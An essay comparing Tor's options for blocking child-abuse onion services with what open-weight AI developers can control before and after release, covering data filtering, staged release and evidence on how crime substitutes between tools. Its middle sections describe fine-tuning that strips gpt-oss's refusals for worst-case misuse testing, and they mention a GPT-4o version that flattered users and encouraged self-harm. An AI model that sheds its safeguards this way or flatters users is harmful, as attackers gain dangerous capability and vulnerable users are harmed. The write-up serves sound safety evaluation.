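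Brian Levine, one of the two Massachusetts researchers, told The Guardian that relay operators have "no opportunity to opt out of the CSAM trade", since they must support all of Tor or none of it. He is right that they cannot refuse particular onion services. The operator of a relay in the middle of a connection can't see whether it is carrying traffic for a newspaper or an abuse forum, so no setting could block only the forum. But some relays do jobs that serve only onion services, such as storing their lists of introduction points. Tor's developers could let volunteers decline those jobs, which would bring those who want to support only anonymous browsing closer to doing so.

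The Tor Project's spokesperson condemned the abuse but told The Guardian that monitoring or blocking content would undermine the privacy and security of millions of legitimate users. The spokesperson also said the organisation worked with groups that use Tor to offer treatment to people struggling with harmful behaviour. The Centre replied that treatment programmes do little about these forums, partly because the forums' members aren't looking for help.

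The Tor Project gives its reasons more fully on its support pages. On one page, it says that it "does not host or control" onion services and cannot identify their owners. On another, it defends its "refusal to build backdoors and censorship into Tor". Besides its points about victims' privacy and criminals' other options, it argues that politicians who favour blocking would be hiding abuse instead of preventing it, and that children will need to speak safely when they grow up. The inability and the refusal are compatible, because the project could be unable to remove a site from its server but still able to make it harder to reach.

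Funders can also put pressure on the maintainers. Gretchen Peters, who runs the Alliance to Counter Crime Online, asked in The Guardian why the US State Department still supported Tor. Sweden's aid agency, Sida, told the newspaper that its money was for training human rights defenders, journalists and abuse survivors, and that it had raised the matter with Tor's leaders. The Open Society Foundations called the allegations alarming and promised to review a grant that had already ended.

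In May 2026, Barker and colleagues turned the Centre's complaint into a recommendation that the Tor Project stop developing onion services or, failing that, build safeguards against child abuse into them. They argued that neither step would undermine anonymous browsing. They accepted that some people need Tor, and warned against treating rights and freedoms as competing absolutes.

### Whether Tor could refuse a known address

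Barker and colleagues refer to Owen and Savage for the details of possible safeguards. In 2015, Owen and Savage suggested blocking abuse sites at the point where a visitor's software looks up an onion service. If every relay that stores the service's list of introduction points withheld it, the visitor could not connect in the normal way.

Today's onion services hide their addresses from the relays that store their lists. The Tor Project describes the process roughly as follows:

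1. The service uses its address to calculate a temporary key, which changes regularly.
2. The temporary key, together with a random value that the directory authorities agree on, determines which relays store the list.
3. A visitor who knows the address does the same calculation and asks one of those relays for the list.
4. The relay finds the list by its temporary key, but it cannot work out the address from the key or read the list, which is encrypted.

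Anyone who has a service's address can calculate its temporary key, but the address can't be calculated from the key. *Improving the Privacy of Tor Onion Services* notes that a relay can therefore recognise a service whose address it already knows, and that many services make their addresses public. In principle, the Canadian Centre could supply the addresses of known abuse sites, the Tor Project could calculate the temporary keys, and relays could refuse requests for them without needing to know who was asking.

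A few willing operators could not do this. In the older design that Owen and Savage studied, six relays stored each list. If half of all relays refused to provide a list, the chance that all six relays storing it would refuse is about 1.6%. If 90% refused, it would still be only 53%. Refusal would therefore have to be a standard feature of Tor's software, and the directory authorities would have to stop relays without it from storing lists. The maintainers could do this but have never tried.

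| Possible action | Could the maintainers do it? | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|
| Delete files from an onion service | No, because they don't control or know the location of the server | None |
| Identify a site's visitors | Only by redesigning Tor | Would put everyone's anonymity at risk |
| Refuse to look up known abuse sites | Yes, but operators could change addresses | Small, unless someone misuses the list |
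| End all onion services | Yes, with a software update | Browsing would continue, but legitimate onion services would close |

### Objections to a refusal list

The main technical objection is that operators would keep changing addresses, and they can add addresses much faster than new material. The Centre found 5,240 onion services hosting CSAM from 10 to 17 March 2024 and 20,918 from 3 to 10 April, but it found only 9% more images and videos in the second period. Some of the increase may reflect changes in how its software searched.

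The list would be small. According to Tampere University, the SafeHorizon project detected 50,000 abuse-related domains in 2025, which would fit in less than three megabytes. Keeping the list current would be harder, because someone would have to check about 137 domains a day at that rate. But a new address is useful only if visitors can find it. A subscription service as large as Kidflix would have to tell a great many people where it had moved, and investigators could read the same announcement.

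A commenter on the Tor Project's 2014 post about onion services raised a more serious problem, which is that abuse sites could hide their contents behind logins, making them harder to identify for the list and harder for police to monitor. Tor already lets an operator issue keys so that only people who have one can read a service's list of introduction points. This suits a small group better than a business seeking thousands of subscribers. A refusal list would probably damage the largest sites most and drive some of their users into smaller, more secretive groups, and it is unknown whether children would be safer as a result.

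Offenders could get around a refusal list, which is a good reason for caution but can't be the maintainers' whole reason for refusing to adopt one. Hostile relay operators also come back after Tor removes them, and the Network Health team keeps removing them because it thinks the protection is worth the effort. If the maintainers rejected a refusal list only because offenders could get around it, they would have to explain why an imperfect defence is acceptable for Tor's users but not for the children in the images.

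The maintainers' claim that blocking would undermine everyone's privacy is convincing for any system that monitors what people read, but less so for a refusal to look up known addresses, which need not identify anyone. The danger there would be that the list could later grow to include other sites. According to Owen and Savage, the Tor Project's stated reason for not blocking abuse sites was that people would then ask it to block more and more categories.

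Nearly every country prohibits CSAM, but once Tor had a working system to block it, a government could ask the Tor Project to block leaked documents or a gay rights group too. At present the maintainers can reply that no such system exists. Owen and Savage answered that the developers already had enough control over the network to block sites or unmask users. That is a fair point about the developers' power, but a government will find it easier to demand another entry on an existing blocklist than to make unwilling developers build one.

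Better rules could reduce the risk. Juha Nurmi, who runs the Ahmia search engine, suggested to The Guardian that several parties in different countries approve each decision with their own cryptographic keys. If five of nine parties had to agree, the same threshold Tor uses to admit a relay, no single government could add a site. The list would also have to stay partly secret, because publishing the addresses would give offenders a directory of abuse sites. Relays could receive only the sites' temporary keys, not their addresses. A newspaper could then check whether its own address was on the list, but the public could not review the rest.

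Relay operators also worry that blocking some sites would make them legally responsible for everything they did not block. That fear might drive volunteers away, whether or not the law works that way.

The technical objections are about how well a refusal list would work and how outsiders could check it. People also disagree, as a matter of values, about whether a partial reduction in abuse would justify giving Tor's maintainers a tool of censorship. Better software might settle some of the technical objections, but it would not persuade people who distrust such a tool to build it.

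### Three outlooks inside Tor

Collier's interviews, conducted before the Canadian Centre's campaign, help explain the maintainers' reluctance. His 26 interviewees, most of them in Europe or the United States, included nine Tor developers, eight relay operators and three onion service developers. He did not set out to interview Tor's users. He describes three outlooks, which he calls the engineer, infrastructuralist and activist worlds. These are simplified types, and some interviewees combined them.

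The engineers believe that the internet gives states and companies choke points from which they can watch and control people, and that Tor exists to remove those choke points. A refusal list would create another one. The engineers also think that taking power away from those who hold it unavoidably leads to some crime, and many think public arguments about crime distract from arguments about power. To improve Tor's reputation, they want to build it into so many products that it becomes as ordinary as encryption. The Brave browser, for example, already offers private browsing through Tor.

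The infrastructuralist outlook was most common among relay operators, who see privacy as a service they provide without judging how people use it. One compared Tor to a knife lying on a table, which could cut an apple or kill a man. The comparison is imperfect because a relay takes part in every connection it carries, while a toolmaker has nothing to do with a knife after selling it. Neutrality also protects operators. Police who trace a crime to an exit relay may raid its operator's home, so many operators run their relays through a company or charity that looks like an ordinary internet provider. They welcome many kinds of users, including the police, because that variety makes them feel less responsible for any particular use.

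Activists became more influential after Edward Snowden revealed US mass surveillance in 2013. They see privacy as a political struggle and want Tor to stand openly for human rights. They think Tor's reputation as the "Dark Web" attracts criminals and puts other people off, so they publicise good uses, train groups they want to support and encourage news organisations to set up onion services. They are more willing than the others to say publicly that some uses of Tor are harmful, and some of them condemn onion services altogether. This makes it harder for them to dismiss the Canadian Centre, which also bases its case on human rights.

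The core contributor who doubted that onion services would save the planet also told Collier that technical people tolerate what happens on them because the technology is "so neat". But elsewhere in the interview the same person praised "structurelessness and chaos" as a value in itself, so someone can dislike onion services and still not want the Tor Project to police them.

### Whether Tor needs onion services

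Levine and Lynn would keep Tor Browser, which they call an important service, and halt onion services. They argue that dissidents can use the browser to publish on ordinary websites in countries with freer speech, and that whistleblowers can use it to contact newspapers through their ordinary sites. They also say onion services give dissidents a false sense of security, because a government with enough resources can find the server. They cite a study in which 83% of onion traffic involved abuse sites, but such figures measure requests and are a poor guide to how many people visit those sites.

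The argument works best for a newspaper that already has a public website. It is weaker for someone whose foreign hosting company might close the site or reveal who pays for it. It doesn't cover messaging applications such as Cwtch, which use onion services to connect people directly and have no ordinary website to use instead. If onion services offer weak protection against a determined government, well-funded police can find abuse sites too. Levine and Lynn could reply that a government may spend heavily to catch one dissident, whereas police have thousands of abuse sites to deal with.

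Nick Mathewson drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance between good and bad uses. In his 2014 post for the Tor Project, he accepted that onion services were hard for ordinary people to use, and he wanted to improve them until many more people used them for personal blogs, secure messages and news. He also argued that a privacy tool nobody abuses would have to be too weak or too awkward for anyone to want.

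Stopping development, as Barker and colleagues recommend, would not close existing onion services immediately. The Tor Project would have to remove support for them from the software, as it did with the older type. That would be crude, but it would avoid the slippery slope, because there would be no list to extend and nobody would have to judge what a site contained. The maintainers therefore have an option between keeping all of Tor open and closing it. They could give up onion services and go on protecting everyone who browses the ordinary web, which is most of Tor's users. This would hurt people who use onion services for good reasons and could not manage with the browser alone, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

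## What a developer can control before and after releasing weights

Tor's maintainers can change the network for everyone who stays on it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot control downloaded copies. Nearly all of the developer's control therefore comes before release.

### A maintained network and a published file

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the difference between closed and open-weight models. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, as Casper and colleagues recount. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a corrected model, but anyone who had the old files could have kept using them.

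People can keep old versions of Tor too, since the code is free to copy and change. But a copied model works as well as the original, while a copy of Tor is of little use without the network. Criminals who copied the software to escape a new restriction would start with no relays and no other users to hide among.

A copied model becomes outdated as better models appear, and its skill at finding software flaws is less useful once people have fixed those flaws. But users can fine-tune an old model or connect it to new tools. And if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could probably still do so five years later.

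### Testing the model an attacker would make

People with enough data, skill and computing power can remove the safeguards in released weights, so checking whether the published version refuses harmful requests reveals little about how people could misuse it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to measure the potential for misuse before it released gpt-oss.

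They imagined an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities held up. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser and specialist material, and in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking puzzles, mostly from competitions.

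The altered model did much better on many of the biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat the researchers' benchmark for human experts on long written questions, but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well on average as o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

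After the cybersecurity training, the model still failed every exercise on a simulated network unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" level in either field. OpenAI published the weights.

Such a test can show that a model is dangerous but can't prove that it is safe, because a later attacker may have better methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and the model's tools simple. They also did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. Because small advances can add up, they advise developers to consider everything a model can do, as well as how much it adds to what existing models can do.

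Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI judged its model by its own rules and without outside oversight. SecureBio ran some of the tests but did not decide whether to release the model. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported testing a harmfully fine-tuned version before release. Thinking Machines has since done so for Inkling, but the practice remains rare.

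### Filtering the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it knows, while filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with weapons-related biology removed. They used harmless knowledge from the same fields as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

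A list of keywords flagged about 8% of the documents. The strictest version of the filter removed all of them, while a milder version used a second program to keep some harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary model on questions about the removed subjects, but about as well on general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models to which the researchers had added safeguards after initial training.

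That is a large improvement, but the earlier standard was weak. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and an attacker could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The harmless material they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and dangerous material could be harder to obtain. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

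Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers included a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. An additional safeguard reduced this problem, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. They note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model. But a novice may need help to understand the passage.

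OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data was not reduced. This may be because half of the material on a subject is still enough to learn it.

Experiments suggest that more thorough filtering works better, at least in small models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless test case. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about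 a thirtyfold cut in computing power. These figures don't measure how much an attacker would have to spend to teach the models what was filtered out.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measures how much medical text an attacker would need to bring a model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered data. While training their model on filtered data, Glarou and Jaggi also repeatedly trained it to get worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone.

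Another method is to train the model on dangerous knowledge in a way that lets the developer remove it later. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module to the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology, and directed most of what the model learned about that subject into its module. A company could then delete the virology module from the model it publishes and keep a complete version on its own servers for approved laboratories.

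The method worked about as well as filtering in models of up to five billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on only about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as many. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that nobody has tried the method on a model as large as the leading ones, and that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

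Cybersecurity is probably the hardest case, because someone who can find a flaw to repair it can also find one to exploit. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an approach that depends on the model keeping its programming skill without much of the hacking skill. Specialised biology models have a different weakness, which is that others can later train them on the excluded data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers later improved some of its dual-use capabilities by fine-tuning it on excluded viral genomes.

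*Position* (2026) raises a political objection, arguing that the methods developers use to remove dangerous knowledge could also remove knowledge that a government dislikes. Someone who filters or manipulates public data could influence other companies' models without those companies knowing. Tor's maintainers have a similar worry about refusing connections to abuse sites. Resistance to fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because it makes a filter harder for dissidents as well as terrorists to undo.

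### Staged release, vetted users and withholding

A developer who is unsure about a model can widen access gradually. Thinking Machines suggests first giving a limited group access to the model on the developer's servers, then opening that service to the public with monitoring, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. The developer can also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, which gives them much of the benefit of having the weights. It can withdraw access at any stage before it publishes the weights.

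Early access also gives defenders time. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let a small group of trusted organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to prepare their defences before the public had access to the model.

Seeing little misuse during a monitored stage is weak evidence that publishing the weights will be safe, because people planning serious misuse have a reason to wait for the weights. The value of waiting depends on how likely monitoring is to reveal a danger. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that publishing a model would cause a net loss of 2,000 units, for an expected loss of 40, and that each month's delay would forgo 5 units of benefits. If three months of monitoring had a 50% chance of revealing the danger, waiting would avoid 20 units of expected loss and forgo 15 units of benefits. With a 25% chance, it would avoid only 10 units, less than the benefits forgone.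 If a competitor published an equally dangerous model during those three months, waiting might avoid almost none of the expected loss.

Developers have some technical compromises between a hosted service and full release. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping part of a model on the developer's server, so that users can't run the model without it. But attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and sending data back and forth slows the model down. A developer could also encrypt the model, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and leading models have many billions.

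Weights given only to vetted organisations can still leak, as described earlier. Withholding them from everyone avoids most of that risk but gives up the benefits of local use. The developer can still publish withheld weights later, but cannot undo publication.

### What remains after release

Once the weights are public, the most obvious control point is the sites that host them. A site can delete a model's page, which makes the model harder to find but does not affect existing copies. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose safeguards people have deliberately removed. Casper and colleagues note that such sites can struggle to find the models that break their rules.

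Removing models from a prominent site closes one source, but users can repost them elsewhere. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models made to depict real people. That July, the news outlet 404 Media reported that users had since copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

A small amount of fine-tuning turns a banned model into a different file, much as the operator of an onion service can move it to a new address. Researchers have developed ways to tell from the weights alone whether one model descends from another. Hosting sites could use these methods to recognise altered copies, but only if their operators chose to check.

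On Hugging Face, a security tool called Guardian already scans models for hidden threats, such as code that could attack the person who downloads them. Like Tor's removal of hostile relays, this scanning protects users but not the people those users might harm.

Cloud companies have more influence over very large models than over smaller ones, because most users have to rent the hardware to run them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes one such model, Kimi K3, as the largest open-weight model in the world. A cloud company could decline to offer such a model or close the account of a customer who misused it. But a customer who rents a machine and installs the model privately is harder to monitor, and another provider may be less strict. This control will also weaken as smaller models become more capable.

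Licences are an even weaker control. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). A licence may restrain a company that fears a lawsuit, but it probably won't stop a criminal who has already decided to break more serious laws.

Developers can also warn defenders, which requires no control over the copies. If a model turns out to be good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, its developer can tell the companies whose products are at risk. Warnings are less useful in biology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years at best. Özcan and colleagues therefore recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.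 An attacker who needs such DNA would have to get past the screening whichever model they used.

### Proposals for conditional release

Thinking Machines proposes that developers repeatedly choose "the most open option the evidence supports". They would consider the model and society's readiness for it, so a model that is too risky today might become safe to publish after defenders improve their systems. But the company has not yet said what evidence should justify moving to the next stage of release, how to measure society's readiness or when to stop. Özcan and colleagues' criticism of OpenAI applies here too, because each company would judge its own models. Thinking Machines also sells a hosted fine-tuning service, which is one of the stages it recommends.

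Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want shared standards instead. Most models could remain open to everyone. For a model that crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download the weights, much as medical databases limit access to patients' data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. The most dangerous models might be unsuitable for any kind of open release.

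The plan relies on government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds, although Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these institutes have different priorities. Some critics say that graded definitions of openness compromise what "open" means. The comparison with medical databases is also imperfect, because a leaked database exposes the people in it, while a leaked model could give a dangerous ability to anyone who obtains a copy.

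In a July 2026 statement, Amodei set out Anthropic's call for mandatory testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He thought banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models would not prevent misuse, because the people most likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. He accepted that testing would have to be worldwide to work, and thought China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest.

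The statement did not define "sufficiently capable". A framework that Anthropic (2026) had published in June would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would exempt universities and small companies, but would also miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed for dangerous models may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

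Critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, also warn that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but thinks restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers from obtaining advanced capabilities.

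Even a fair and well-run test will sometimes pass a dangerous model. A developer can correct that mistake only if the model is closed, so testing open and closed models equally may require a wider margin of safety for open ones.

### How these powers compare with Tor's

| Power | Tor's maintainers | Developer of a published model |
|---|---|---|
| Change the tool for existing users | Yes, by ending support for old versions | No, but can offer a replacement |
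| Restrict kinds of use | Partly, through Tor's design and default exit policy | Partly, but only before release |
| Exclude someone harmful | Can remove hostile relays but not users | No |
| See how people use it | Only rough totals | Only download counts, where a hosting site provides them |
| Block a known criminal site or harmful version | Could make known abuse sites harder to reach, but choose not to | No, but hosting sites can remove their own copies |
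| Shut it down | Yes | No |

Tor's developers and the developer of an open-weight model know similarly little about their users. The main difference is that Tor's developers can correct a mistake after release. They could still end onion services, whereas a model developer who discovered a serious danger could only warn people, ask hosting sites for help and build the next model differently.

This also affects the premise that nobody can exclude criminals without destroying the good that the technology does. Unlike Tor's maintainers, a model's developer can exclude some criminals while the weights stay on its servers, as OpenAI did when it disabled the account it linked to the hacker in China. The developer gives up this ability by publishing the weights, so it can't justify publishing by saying that it won't be able to exclude criminals afterwards. It can still argue that exclusion does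 too much harm, for example because a dissident may have no safe way to pass vetting. But that argument depends on how much good open access does, and Tor's inability to choose its users doesn't support it.

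## Whether criminals would manage without the tool

A developer's inability to take back a model matters less if criminals would have found something just as useful elsewhere. Tor's defenders have made this argument about Tor for more than twenty years, though they now make it more cautiously.

### What Tor's developers claimed in 2005 and what they claim now

In February 2005 a newcomer to Tor's mailing list, who was thinking of donating bandwidth, asked whether Tor's good uses outweighed its bad ones. Dingledine (2005) replied in *questions of morality* with a passage from the project's FAQ, which opens, "Criminals can already do bad things." The developers reasoned that people willing to break the law already had ways to get better privacy than Tor offered. Such people could steal a phone, use it and throw it in a ditch, launch attacks from computers they had broken into abroad, or spread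 viruses that took over millions of Windows machines. The developers intended Tor for ordinary people who obeyed the law and had no such options.

The Tor Project used to claim that criminals had better options than Tor. It now argues only that they have other options, so taking Tor away seems unlikely to stop them. On another page it lists some of these options, including botnets, stolen phones, hacked hosting accounts, the post, couriers and corrupt officials.

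If the 2005 claim were true, criminals on Tor would be using an inferior tool, and closing Tor would not reduce crime. The current claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't show that closing Tor would have no effect on crime, because a drug dealer who would go on dealing without Tor may still sell far more with it.

The methods on the 2005 list also suit hackers better than other criminals. A stolen phone can hide where one call came from, but it can't help thousands of customers find the same shop every day. The list predates Silk Road, the first large drug market on Tor, which opened in 2011. Someone willing to buy illegal pills online may lack the skill or nerve to hijack other people's computers.

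### How to calculate marginal harm

Marginal harm (*H* − *H*₀ in the argument for keeping Tor open) is the difference a tool makes to total harm. It consists of the harm from offences that would not happen without the tool and the extra harm from offences that would happen anyway but go better for the offender with it.

Suppose that offenders commit *N* offences a year with a tool, each causing an average harm *h*. Without the tool, a share *r* of these offences would still happen, and each of those would cause *d* less harm. The marginal harm is then

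*M* = (1 − *r*)*Nh* + *rNd*.

The share *r* measures substitution. People who say that criminals would manage without the tool usually mean that *r* is high, but their argument also requires *d* to be small.

The following table gives the marginal harm of 10,000 offences committed with the tool, each causing one unit of harm.

| Extra harm the tool adds to offences that would happen anyway (*d*) | 95% would happen anyway | 40% would happen anyway |
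|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 6,000 |
| 0.2 units each | 2,400 | 6,800 |
| −0.1 units each | −450 | 5,600 |

If 95% of the offences would happen without the tool, and the tool makes them no more harmful, closing it would prevent only 5% of the harm. But if the tool makes those offences somewhat worse, closing it would prevent almost a quarter of the harm, most of it from offenders who would have carried on anyway. Even if every offence would happen without the tool, the tool would still add 2,000 units of harm.

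A negative *d* means the substitute does more harm than the tool. For example, if hackers without Tor hid their location by hijacking strangers' computers, those strangers would be additional victims. At 95% substitution, closing the tool would then make matters slightly worse.

### What happened when drug markets closed

Police have closed many drug markets on Tor, which has let researchers see how quickly the trade recovers. After Silk Road closed in October 2013, the number of dealers on one rival market doubled within six weeks and the number on another more than quadrupled.

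Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, studied Operation Onymous, in which police from the United States and 16 European countries seized several markets in November 2014. They used records from five of the largest markets, three of which police closed, for the 41 weeks up to the operation and the 21 weeks after it. They estimated sales from the number of feedback messages, since buyers usually leave feedback.

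Sales fell for about nine weeks, including on the two markets police had not touched. They then recovered, and two months after the operation they appeared to be twice as high as before it. Dealers did not raise their prices, although one might expect them to if drugs had become scarce or riskier to sell.

Yet few of the displaced dealers seemed to have moved. Of those who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% were selling on the two surviving markets after four weeks and 8% after twelve. Others may have changed their names, joined smaller markets, gone back to selling offline or stopped, but the researchers could not tell which.

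Measuring substitution by counting dealers would therefore give a very low figure, while counting sales would imply that the trade had more than replaced what it lost. Sales are closer to what *r* measures, since a drug does the same harm whoever sells it. But the markets had been growing before the operation, so some of the later increase would probably have happened anyway, and sales might have risen further without the operation. The data were also patchy, with some weeks missing.

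A broader study, *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, followed 39 markets from 2013 to 2015. The number of dealers dropped by 627 after Operation Onymous and by 910 after Evolution, then the largest market, later closed.

In 2017 police closed AlphaBay and Hansa, after secretly running Hansa for nearly a month. *Lost in the Dream?* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) looked for the effect on Dream Market, a competing market, by monitoring its forum. Dream Market had been gaining about 20 users a day, but from July it gained more than 60 a day. By September its user base had nearly doubled since the start of the year, to almost 20,000.

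Of the 220 dealers who joined in July and August, Van Wegberg and Verburgh traced 131 to the closed markets. About half of the 220 had come from AlphaBay alone, but only 2% from Hansa alone. The other 89 dealers (40%) had no traceable past. Some may have been new to the business, but the number of such dealers grew just after police revealed that they had been running Hansa, which suggests that others were abandoning their old identities. A dealer who does this loses the reputation that attracts customers. In the formula, the dealer's offences would continue, but perhaps with fewer sales.

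According to the US attorney general, AlphaBay had more than 40,000 dealers, so the 131 are a tiny fraction of those displaced. Others may have already had accounts on Dream Market, gone elsewhere or given up. The researchers followed events for only about two months, and the search engine they used to trace dealers has since closed, so nobody can repeat the study in the same way.

The online drug trade survived. Archetyp had more than half a million active users and 17,000 listings before European police closed it in June 2025, according to *An archetypal drug market*, an article by the organised-crime research group GI-TOC.

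### Why moving between markets does not show what would happen without Tor

Nearly all the substitution in these studies was from one Tor site to another. The dealers who moved to Dream Market kept the same software, kind of customers and protection from the police. The studies therefore show that closing one market while Tor stays open does little lasting damage to the trade, but they can't show how many of these sales would happen if Tor did not exist.

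Market closures suggest an upper limit, at least in the short run, on how many dealers would carry on without Tor. When a market closes, its dealers can move to another Tor market or to anything outside Tor. If Tor closed, they would have only the outside options, so no more of them should be expected to carry on than after a market closure. Sales fell for nine weeks after Operation Onymous, even though almost identical markets were available. Without Tor, the drop would presumably have been deeper and longer.

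This limit is less reliable over several years, because without Tor criminals would have a reason to build replacements that are not worth the trouble while Tor is free and works well. After earlier police operations, dealers and buyers were already discussing markets with no central site for police to seize.

Other evidence suggests that drug dealers would manage without Tor. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni put Silk Road's sales at about $80 million a year, much less than 1% of the world's illicit drug trade, so nearly everyone who sold drugs was already doing it some other way. Some of Silk Road's customers may not have bought from a street dealer instead, because they didn't know one or were too frightened. Those who did would have faced a greater risk of violence from buying in person from strangers. For the drug trade, then, *r* is probably high and *d* could even be negative.

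### Whether abuse forums depend on Tor

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection argues nearly the opposite about child sexual abuse material. It says distribution on such a large scale "would not be possible" without Tor's forums. By its account, hundreds of thousands of anonymous users take part in these forums, where they publish tens of thousands of links to collections stored on the ordinary web and exchange advice on avoiding detection.

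This claim is compatible with the Tor Project's argument that an individual offender would find another way, because the Centre is concerned with what offenders can do as a large organised group. Suppose that without Tor, all 100,000 members of a forum carried on in private groups of 50. Substitution would be complete, since nobody would have stopped. But a link that once reached 100,000 people would reach 50 until someone passed it on, so *d* could be very large.

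Most of the files that the Centre found through Tor were on ordinary companies' servers, so offenders don't need Tor to store them. They do seem to need somewhere to share links with many strangers without being identified. Encrypted messaging services may provide part of this, but nobody has measured how well they would replace the forums. Unlike drug dealers, these offenders have no large offline trade to fall back on, so the argument that they would manage without Tor is considerably weaker.

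How well the argument works for Tor therefore depends on the crime. It is strong for hackers, who do have the options Dingledine listed, and fairly strong for drug dealers, but it is mostly an assumption for abuse forums.

### How researchers judged open-weight models in 2024

In the debate about AI, people usually speak of marginal *risk*, because much of the harm they worry about has not happened. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for assessing it. The framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises as follows:

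1. Specify the threat, meaning who might misuse the model and how.
2. Assess the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what publishing the weights would add to the risk.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The framework helps explain why people disagreed, since some studies had covered only some of its steps. For instance, showing that a model can explain how to do something dangerous is little evidence of marginal risk if a library book explains it just as well. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the research was insufficient to establish how much risk open models added beyond existing technology.

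In July of that year, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) adopted a similar approach. It counted a risk as marginal only if open weights increased it more than closed models, other technologies and the weights already in circulation each did. NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It thought that in the near term models might help cyberattackers most with phishing. It recommended neither restricting open weights nor ruling out restrictions, and advised the government to monitor how far open models were behind closed ones.

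Those were reasonable conclusions about the models of early 2024. Since then, open-weight models have become able to do work that a web search can't. Kimi K3 once completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings compiled by the research group Epoch AI, reports that in October 2026 researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release. A search engine could have found the published fixes, but someone would still have had to write the attacks.

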